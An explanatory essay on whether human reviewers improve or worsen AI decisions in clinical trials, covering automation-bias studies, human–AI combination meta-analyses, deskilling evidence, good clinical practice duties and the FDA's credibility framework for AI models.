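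A reviewer who can correct the AI's errors can also overturn its correct answers. Suppose the AI is wrong in 40 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer catches half of these errors but also overturns 3% of the correct answers. The review removes 20 errors and adds about 29. In general, if *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overturns, review reduces the number of errors only when *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*). This condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who still catches half of them must overturn fewer than 5 of the 990 correct answers to reduce the number of errors.

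*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. Critics of human review conclude that, where AI is consistently better, a reviewer adds "noise rather than signal". How often that happens has to be measured, and it probably varies a lot between tasks.

Counting errors also gives them all the same weight. A reviewer who wrongly excludes a few eligible patients but stops one fatal enrolment may well be worth having. Even so, a site can guard against unforeseen errors without having a person decide every case. Researchers found the asthma problem by examining the model, not by reviewing patients one at a time. A site could plant difficult test cases, compare the AI's decisions with what later happened to patients, and stop using it if something looked wrong.

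### The cost of insisting on a person

If AI is more accurate at a task, a rule that a person must do it exposes participants to avoidable harm. At the error rates in the heart-failure evaluation, study staff would wrongly pass about 160 of 1,000 ineligible candidates, and the software about 60. The rule would therefore let about 100 more people pass screening for a drug that they should not take under the protocol, though later checks might catch some of them.

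In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London argues that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and underestimate methods that use a formula to combine the data. If he is right, the people best placed to defend human judgement cannot reliably assess how good it is.

An August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* goes further, arguing, according to Medical Economics, that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together, and that people who step in to correct it will probably make its results worse. Its authors include the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the health technology executive Neal Khosla, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Commercial interests are a reason to check the argument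 carefully, though they do not refute it. The essay's prediction, as quoted by epocrates, covers only five cognitive tasks, and epocrates notes that physical procedures will keep clinicians involved regardless.

A doctor's ability to give reasons may not be enough to justify leaving decisions to her, even though nobody can fully explain what goes on inside a neural network. Medicine has often done without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Plausible explanations have also turned out to be wrong. For decades surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer coming back, until trials showed the theory was false. A doctor may also construct her reasons after deciding, and an equally qualified colleague might have decided differently. Giubilini reports that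 the philosopher Daniel Tigard makes a similar point about hidden bias. In his view, people still hold a doctor responsible for her decision even though such bias can shape it without her knowledge.

This reply should carry particular weight with people who run trials. They run trials because a tested result is more trustworthy than a persuasive explanation, so it would be odd for them to reject a well-tested AI because nobody can explain it.

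Some philosophers and bioethicists still defend explanations. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer a system they can understand to a more accurate one they can't, and that this gives designers a reason to build the first kind. A system's accuracy doesn't help anyone if doctors refuse to use it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team and help clinicians justify their decisions. These are good reasons to build AI that people can work with, but they don't show that a person should overrule AI that is better at the task.

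### The reviewer who absorbs the blame

A rule that a person must sign may also be unfair to the signer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people with little control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. The nearest human operator then protects the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

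Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was actually losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters for weeks. Newspapers and much of the later commentary still blamed human error.

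The investigator with thirty green ticks is in a similar position. The sponsor chose the software, someone else designed the screen, and the hospital decided how many patients he would see that day. If the software passes a patient whom the drug then injures, his signature is on the form. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. It gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her choice, and the patient comes to harm if the tool was right, which leaves a reviewer in her position little freedom to disagree.

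Physicians in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) accepted that responsibility stayed with them, but pointed out that they had no control over how the systems were designed or worked.

Elish's argument seriously weakens the case for nominal sign-off, which protects neither the patient nor the investigator. It does much less damage to the case for support, where the investigator has the time, information and authority to form an independent view. A sponsor that cannot provide these would do better to say openly that the software decides and take responsibility for its decisions.

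### Decisions about values

The arguments for human judgement are stronger on questions of value than on questions of fact, where they have so far done rather badly. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) argues that people must always make the final decision in the ethical planning and oversight of research, because it involves value judgements. One reason it gives is that today's AI cannot make such judgements with human empathy and a grasp of the local culture. That may change, and Lantos would probably dispute that it is true even now. The other reason is that handing the decision over would be an abdication of moral responsibility, an objection that applies however good AI becomes.

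An AI's better performance matters less in deciding whether a risk is acceptable than in making a diagnosis, because nobody can check the answer in the same way. If a radiologist and an AI disagree about a tumour, a later scan or biopsy may show who was right, but no test will show whether a one-in-fifty risk of bleeding was acceptable for the woman who took it. Researchers could measure how well an AI predicts her choice, and it might do so better than her investigator or even her husband. But correctly predicting that she would agree to take part does not mean that she has agreed. Likewise, perfectly predicting an ethics committee's rulings would not amount to approving a study. The woman can accept the risk because it is her body, and the committee can approve a study because society has given it that job.

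Another argument is that participants are owed a human decision. A trial asks people to take risks partly for the benefit of future patients. Whoever asks this of a participant owes her a justification, and should be a person she can question and hold to what they said, and who can change their mind. Software can generate reasons, but it is not the one asking her to take the risk, so a person should decide. Investigators need this argument more than ordinary doctors do, because they can't always say that they acted in the patient's best interest.

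Patients in the prostate cancer study wanted much the same thing, although they were talking about care, not research. One said there "has to be a physician behind it". Such preferences could change as people get used to AI, but the obligation to participants would remain, because it comes from what researchers ask of them.

The principle of support, not substitution, has limits. A participant is owed a person's decision about whether to ask her to accept the trial's risks and whether to keep her in the trial. But she is also owed an accurate reading of her scan, and if AI reads it more accurately than a radiologist, the AI's reading serves her better.

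Suppose AI has proved better than the trial's radiologists at telling whether a tumour has grown. Someone should still make sure it has the facts it needs, such as that surgery last month scarred the tissue. Someone should also watch for new kinds of error and be able to stop the AI, and a named person should answer for relying on it. None of this requires a radiologist to assess every scan independently. The patient and the investigator should still decide whether she stays on the drug, because that depends on how she weighs more months of treatment against more months of sickness.

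In some trials nobody will be able to show that AI is better, even at questions of fact. If a new drug has only been given to twelve people, there are very few known answers about which rashes it causes against which to test the AI. The AI's success with older drugs is some evidence that it will do well with this one, but it has not yet been proven better than an investigator who disagrees with it.

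Decisions that seem factual can also depend on values. The designers of Matthias's lung cancer system had to decide how many false alarms were worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise the alarm whenever the chance of cancer is above 1 in 10. If the two are equally bad, it should do so only above 1 in 2. Better data cannot settle which ratio is right. So even if a trial lets AI read the scans by itself, people still need to choose the threshold and be able to defend it to the participants whose treatment depends on it.

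## Does human review catch the errors of AI?

Most tests of how well people correct an AI's mistakes have involved doctors making diagnoses. The doctors caught some of the AI's errors but accepted many others. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in AI advice and counting the ones that reviewers miss. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to judge their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.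 For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Looking at the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician.

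This trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice that the second group never got. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another simulation, with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy to significantly below baseline.

Radiologists reading mammograms deferred even more. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image appeared beside a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

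| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the second kind wrong. The experiment used no real AI, and the researchers chose how many suggestions would be wrong, so the figures show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, but not how often a real product would mislead them.

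The problem may not be specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Bad advice lowered accuracy under either label, so a site wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem by replacing the AI with a colleague's opinion.

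Other results are more reassuring. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. When GPT-4 offered a wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, the radiologists gave the same wrong answer in about 25% to 31% of cases, though they might have made some of those mistakes unaided. In a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical language model, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists overseeing the model usually spot these. But the 6.5% figure also comes from cardiologists, so it would leave out any fabrications they missed.

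Some of the variation may come from who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three gave experts a task from their own work and found much weaker evidence. All four studies without such evidence also used experts on familiar tasks. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies came from people with no incentive to review carefully.

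This is encouraging for investigators, who know their patients and are responsible for them. Still, the mammogram readers were also experts doing familiar work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so a good result in one clinic is weak evidence about results in another.

### Better than the person, worse than the AI

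Human review can be worthwhile even if the reviewer misses some of the AI's errors. To test whether it is, an experiment has to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that did so, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and other fields. To combine experiments with different scoring, it expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.23, a small effect.

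Combining people and AI beat either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The combination also did worse than the better of the two when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). It did better when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), although so few experiments tested this that the gain could be chance. Most of the judgements that protect trial participants are choices between fixed options, such as eligible or ineligible.

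One research team in the analysis gave people the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

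Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, an investigator answers 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 72 questions and both wrong on 2. They will disagree on the other 26, where the AI is right 18 times and the investigator 8 times. For the pair to beat the AI alone, the investigator has to settle more than 18 of those 26 disagreements correctly, or over two-thirds. If he settles them by tossing a coin, the pair will get about 85 questions right, more than he would alone but fewer than the AI would. If the two were equally accurate, the pair would beat both as long as he settled disagreements better than a coin toss.

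An investigator and an AI together do better than either alone when they make different mistakes and the investigator can tell whose answer to trust. He has much more to base that judgement on if he has examined the patient and learned something the AI doesn't know than if he has only reread the notes the AI has already processed.

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with the usual resources, either alone or with a language model as well. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only the usual resources. A later randomised trial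 of GPT-4 on patient care tasks did find a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

AI has improved greatly since 2023, but the overall pattern has held. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and pool 420 papers on people working with generative AI, nearly all of them outside the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (effect size 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any single use.

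These averages fit the *JAMA* essay's prediction about people who correct a better AI, but they don't show that it always holds. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but it suggests that the heart-failure site might get better results if software found the relevant sentences in the notes and the investigator worked out why the patient is breathless. When both answer the same question, the investigator mainly settles disagreements, which people often do badly.

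### Judging first and judging in a hurry

One way to protect reviewers' independence is to have them decide before they see the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert's estimate moved across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

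Judging first did not prevent automation bias, and on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. They would be a larger share of the cases with wrong advice.

The same experiment put some of the assessments under time pressure. The experts gave up right answers about as often as without it, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. The numbers were too small for a proper statistical test. The finding is also hard to apply to eligibility decisions, which are either right or wrong, and matters more for measurements such as the size of a tumour.

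There is little evidence on the best order of work. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of people and AI working together in health care. They found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the two worked in sequence, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. This doesn't settle whether investigators should write down their own answer first, since they could do that and still consider it alongside the AI's output afterwards.

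A recorded first judgement also makes the effect of the AI visible. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, including one where 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from 504 video clips. Researchers could therefore tell whether the advice had corrected a clinician's mistake or led the clinician to abandon a correct answer. With only the final answer, they could not have told whether a clinician who agreed with the AI had been persuaded by it or had already reached the same view.

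### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Review also depends on people's skill at noticing errors, which regular use of AI might erode. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

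The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compares two periods, not randomly assigned groups of doctors, so other changes between the periods could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest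 starting rates, which may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Differences between the patients are a less convincing explanation for the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so it isn't clear that the endoscopists were missing the most dangerous growths.

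A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, that final rate was no different from their starting rate.

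Both studies may be right, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill could disappear once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary loss would matter at a trial site that uses AI all week and has to manage without it when the system fails. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Every endoscopist went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

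The Polish result matters for the design of trials that test AI, because in many of them the same doctors work with AI on some patients and without it on others. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the comparison will overstate the AI's benefit. In Poland, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without it in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced.

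### Do explanations and warnings help?

To help reviewers, designers often have the AI explain its output. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The experiment with 101 radiologists tested the format of the explanation directly by randomising them to one of three kinds of GPT-4 output or to no AI.

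| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

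The ranked list was associated with the most deference to a wrong first suggestion. This is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no reasoning, and the AI that gave the reasoning was also right slightly more often. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for the AI's correctness, but it was not significant among the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The reasoning may have helped radiologists accept correct answers more than it helped them spot wrong ones.

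Explanations may work better when people find out afterwards whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Explanations with such feedback were associated with human–AI combinations that outperformed both the human and the AI alone, while explanations without it were associated with combinations that did worse than the better of the two. This is a comparison between studies, so other differences between them could explain the result. If the finding holds, explanations may be less useful in eligibility screening, because nobody may ever learn that the site wrongly turned a patient away.

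Some evidence supports warning physicians about particular AI answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating came from three other language models, so these physicians were in effect getting a second opinion, and the result doesn't show that an AI's confidence in its own answers would help as much. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, since the same physicians saw both.

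Another remedy is to show the AI's advice only when it is likely to be reliable. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more conditions that patients had (false negatives). They may have assumed that a patient did not have the condition when the AI gave no advice. An AI screener that gives no result for patients it is uncertain about could cause the same mistake, so the site would need to mark those patients as unassessed.

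The effect of training in AI is harder to judge, because the main trials gave it to everyone. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points, though the drop might have been larger without it. General clinical training seems to help. In a breast-imaging simulation with 20 radiology residents, the more advanced residents were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), although *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* cautions that such a large effect needs to be confirmed in a bigger group.

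### From diagnosis to trial work

Almost all of this evidence is about diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025 and found them concentrated in diagnostic interpretation, with fewer on screening, treatment decisions and administration. Most of the studies measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

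The findings should apply best to trial tasks that are essentially diagnosis. A radiologist who measures tumours for a trial does much the same work as one who measures them for a clinic, and will probably defer to a wrong AI measurement about as often. Assessing eligibility is a little different because an investigator can often check the software's answer against a sentence in the notes, and automation bias tends to be weaker when an answer is easy to verify. Checking the notes helps much more with a potassium level than with the cause of a patient's breathlessness.

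Errors in real trials are also likely to be rarer than in the experiments, where the AI was wrong in 30% to 50% of the cases that counted. The heart-failure screener, for example, wrongly passed about 6 of every 100 ineligible patients. Seeing an error every few minutes gives a reviewer reason to stay alert, but an investigator who sees one or two in an afternoon may stop looking. If so, the experiments overestimate how many errors investigators would catch.

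Some randomised evidence comes from trial recruitment. Guido and colleagues found that people working with AI pre-screened cancer patients as accurately as manual chart review did, and in much less time. There is less evidence for other trial tasks. None of the experiments described here included deliberately wrong AI advice about whether a drug had caused a participant's rash, whether a participant understood what she was consenting to, or whether interim results justified stopping the trial.

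Such experiments would be difficult to run. Nobody may ever know for certain what caused the rash, so researchers would struggle to say which advice was wrong. A data monitoring committee decides as a group, so its members might catch errors that one person would miss, or they might all defer to the same polished summary. As of January 2026, Hosseini and colleagues knew of no published study that had tested whether the customised chatbots offered for reviewing ethics applications are valid or reliable.

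## What must investigators do before AI is used in a trial?

Human review catches only some of an AI's errors, so investigators need to do much of the work of protecting participants before they screen the first patient. They have to know which decision the AI will inform, how well it performs on patients like theirs, and how much it may do before a person reviews its output. They can get some of this information from the sponsor, which is responsible for much of the testing, and from the software vendor, which often knows things about the product that nobody else does.

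### Who is responsible for what

Good clinical practice sets out most of these duties. The current text, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), combines the main guideline with Annex 2. The main guideline has applied in the EU since July 2025. Annex 2, which takes effect there on 15 January 2027, adds advice on trials that take place partly in people's homes, build on usual care or reuse existing health data. The 80-page text does not mention AI, but ICH meant the guideline to be "media neutral" so that it could accommodate different technologies, and its rules on staff, contractors and computerised systems apply to AI too.

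Under the guideline, the physician in charge of medical decisions must be an investigator or sub-investigator, but other "appropriately qualified healthcare professionals" may provide care and make medical decisions. Software is not a healthcare professional, so on a plain reading an investigator can delegate a dosing decision to a colleague but not to an AI system. The investigator should also assess whether the drug caused a serious adverse event, promptly review data that affect a participant's eligibility, treatment or safety, and have "sufficient time" to run the trial properly. An investigator who has to skim thirty AI suggestions to get through them all arguably lacks that time.

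Annex 2 is more flexible about supervision. Depending on the risk, an investigator's oversight can range from direct supervision to "only the review of essential records". A weekly check of a sample might therefore be enough for a low-risk task. But the activities that Annex 2 says the investigator must oversee include starting the drug, continuing it and adjusting the dose, which are medical decisions under the main guideline.

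Someone also has to validate the software, which means showing that it does what the trial needs, completely, accurately and reliably. Who does this depends mainly on who brought it into the trial.

| Who brings in the system | Example | Who checks that it is fit for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor | A screening tool supplied to every site | The sponsor |
| The investigator or hospital, for the trial | A language model bought to read candidates' notes | The investigator or hospital |
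| The hospital, for routine care | An AI feature already in its health records | The sponsor, before the trial uses it |

The guideline makes the responsible party answerable for validating a system, even when another company developed it. A site that buys its own screener for a trial therefore takes on a duty that many investigators would expect to be the vendor's. The amount of testing should reflect the system's purpose and how much it could affect participants or the results. The guideline lists dosing and dose changes among the critical functions that need testing.

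The guideline defines a "service provider" as a person or organisation, so the term covers a vendor that does part of the trial's work, but not the vendor's software. The sponsor has to assess whether the vendor is suitable and should have access to information such as its procedures and performance figures. The vendor should manage the quality of its work and report incidents that might affect participants' safety or the results. The sponsor and the investigator each remain ultimately responsible for their own tasks, even when a vendor carries them out.

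If the sponsor proposes a service provider for work that is the investigator's responsibility, the sponsor must give the investigator information about the provider, and the investigator makes the final decision on whether it is appropriate. This rule clearly covers a company that screens patients for the investigator, but less clearly covers software that the sponsor simply installs at every site. An investigator who distrusts that software can still decline to join the trial.

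### When the vendor will not show how the system works

Few vendors will let investigators inspect a commercial model, and inspecting it might not teach them much. They can still test how well it performs without seeing its code. WHO describes a proprietary model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An American supplier of health records had built the model and tested it on its own patient records. Independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for nearly one in five hospitalised patients. The company contested the finding but later released a new version, with different input data and advice to hospitals on tuning the model to local needs.

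A site can do the same on a smaller scale without exposing participants to the AI's mistakes. It can run the system on old records for which staff already know the right answers. It can also run it in silent mode, on live cases with the output hidden from the people making the decisions.

The investigator or sponsor can ask for information that only the vendor can supply: which patients the developers trained and tested the model on, how it performed in each group, and what failures they already know about. The contract can require the vendor to keep the same version throughout the trial or give notice before changing it, to preserve a log of every output, and to let inspectors see the records. The vendor may have a legitimate commercial reason to refuse, but that does not make the system safer for the patient. If the vendor does refuse, the investigator can give the system a smaller job,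 such as finding the sentences about breathlessness without saying whether the patient is eligible, so that a nurse can check each one in the notes. If even that is too risky, the investigator should not use the system.

### Assessing the risk

Investigators should start a risk assessment by specifying one decision that the AI will inform, in enough detail that people can say what a wrong answer would be and who it would harm. "Should a nurse invite this patient to a screening visit?" is specific enough, but "AI will help with recruitment" could mean choosing whom to telephone or deciding who may take the drug. Software that informs several decisions needs a separate assessment for each.

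Investigators must next define the context of use, which is the AI's role and scope in that decision. For the heart-failure screener, they might specify that version 3 reads English clinic notes from the past year, marks whether they record symptoms of heart failure and shows the relevant sentences to a research nurse, who also has the full record. It does not assess kidney function. Writing this down makes it easier to notice when the use has changed. If the site starts using the screener on notes in Polish, or to rule patients out, the old test results no longer show that it is safe.

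Next, an investigator can assess the possible harms with the three questions that good clinical practice has sponsors ask: how likely each harm is, how easily someone would detect it, and what it would do to participants and to the reliability of the results. If the screener wrongly passes a patient with lung disease, the physical examination may reveal the mistake. If it wrongly rejects a patient, perhaps nobody will look at her notes again. The rejection does her less direct harm than an unsafe drug would, but it is much harder to detect, and if it happens more often to one group of patients, the trial's results may not apply to them. Harm can also occur without an error. WHO points out that recruitment software can correctly infer that people have a condition they did not know about and might not have wanted to know about.

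Validation comes next and must involve a comparable population. Developers often rely on internal validation, which uses their own held-back data, or external validation, which uses an independent dataset. WHO also wants them to evaluate performance in real-world conditions. It would let the amount of testing vary with the task, and a simple program for copying data from a public website might need none. For a screener, comparability includes the language of the notes, how the clinic writes them, how sick the patients are and how common the condition is, as well as age and sex.

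A local test also has to be large enough. Suppose a site tries the screener on 50 patients it knows to be eligible, and the screener finds 46 of them. That is 92%, about what the published evaluation found, but with so few patients the true figure could plausibly be between 81% and 98%. Even if a system makes no errors in *n* cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). So 100 cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of 3%, and it would take about 3,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single hospital can probably detect a gross failure, such as a screener that can't process the hospital's notes, but the sponsor will usually need to combine data from many sites to rule out rare and dangerous errors.

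The investigator can sensibly set the AI's degree of autonomy only after this. The AI might retrieve information, recommend an answer, act unless someone objects within a set time, or act at once. The choice should depend on the harms and the test results. The investigator should also decide what staff do in awkward cases, such as when the AI gives no answer or when they disagree with it.

*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) proposes a similar approach for trial sites, linking the AI's autonomy to the maturity of the evidence, the effect on the trial and the site's capacity to manage the system. The paper scores the evidence for each use of AI from 0 to 8, with up to two points each for the type of study, how realistic the data were, whether researchers had tested the tool within a working process, and whether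 they had reported on oversight and validation. No use scored above 6. Even the evidence on matching patients to trials, which was among the strongest, came mostly from old records or simulated screening.

Nobody has validated the framework, and the scores reflect the judgement of its three creators, who selected sources by relevance instead of appraising every eligible study. They also recorded accuracy separately from the score. Still, the low scores are a good reason for a site to do its own testing before it gives a system much autonomy.

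The last step is to document the result. Wójcik and colleagues suggest a useful standard, which is whether an inspector could later reconstruct a decision that the AI influenced. For the 71-year-old woman, the inspector would need the screener's version, the notes it read, its answer, and the reviewer's name, decision and reasons. The assessment record should also name whoever can suspend the system. The ethics committee will need the assessment when it reviews the trial, and staff will need it afterwards to check whether the AI is still performing as expected.

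### The FDA's credibility framework

The FDA has published a more formal method for sponsors. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, covers AI that produces information or data about whether a drug is safe, effective or of good quality. The aim is to establish credibility, meaning justified trust in a model's output for a particular context of use. It has seven steps:

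1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

The third step, assessing model risk, determines how demanding the remaining steps will be. Model risk combines *model influence*, how much the AI's output counts relative to other evidence, with *decision consequence*, how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. Model risk depends on how the AI is used, so the same model can be low-risk in one trial and high-risk in another.

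The FDA illustrates this with an imaginary drug that has caused a life-threatening reaction in some participants. The sponsor wants a model to predict who is at low risk, so that those people can go home after a dose while the others stay in hospital for 24 hours. The model's prediction alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment, so the consequence is high too. The model risk is therefore high, and the sponsor would need correspondingly strong evidence.

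If a model is found inadequate at the seventh step, the sponsor can add other evidence to the decision so that the model counts for less, test the model more rigorously or train it on more data, introduce controls to reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. Otherwise, the sponsor has to revise or abandon the context of use. In the imaginary trial, the sponsor could have a physician review a blood test before anyone goes home.

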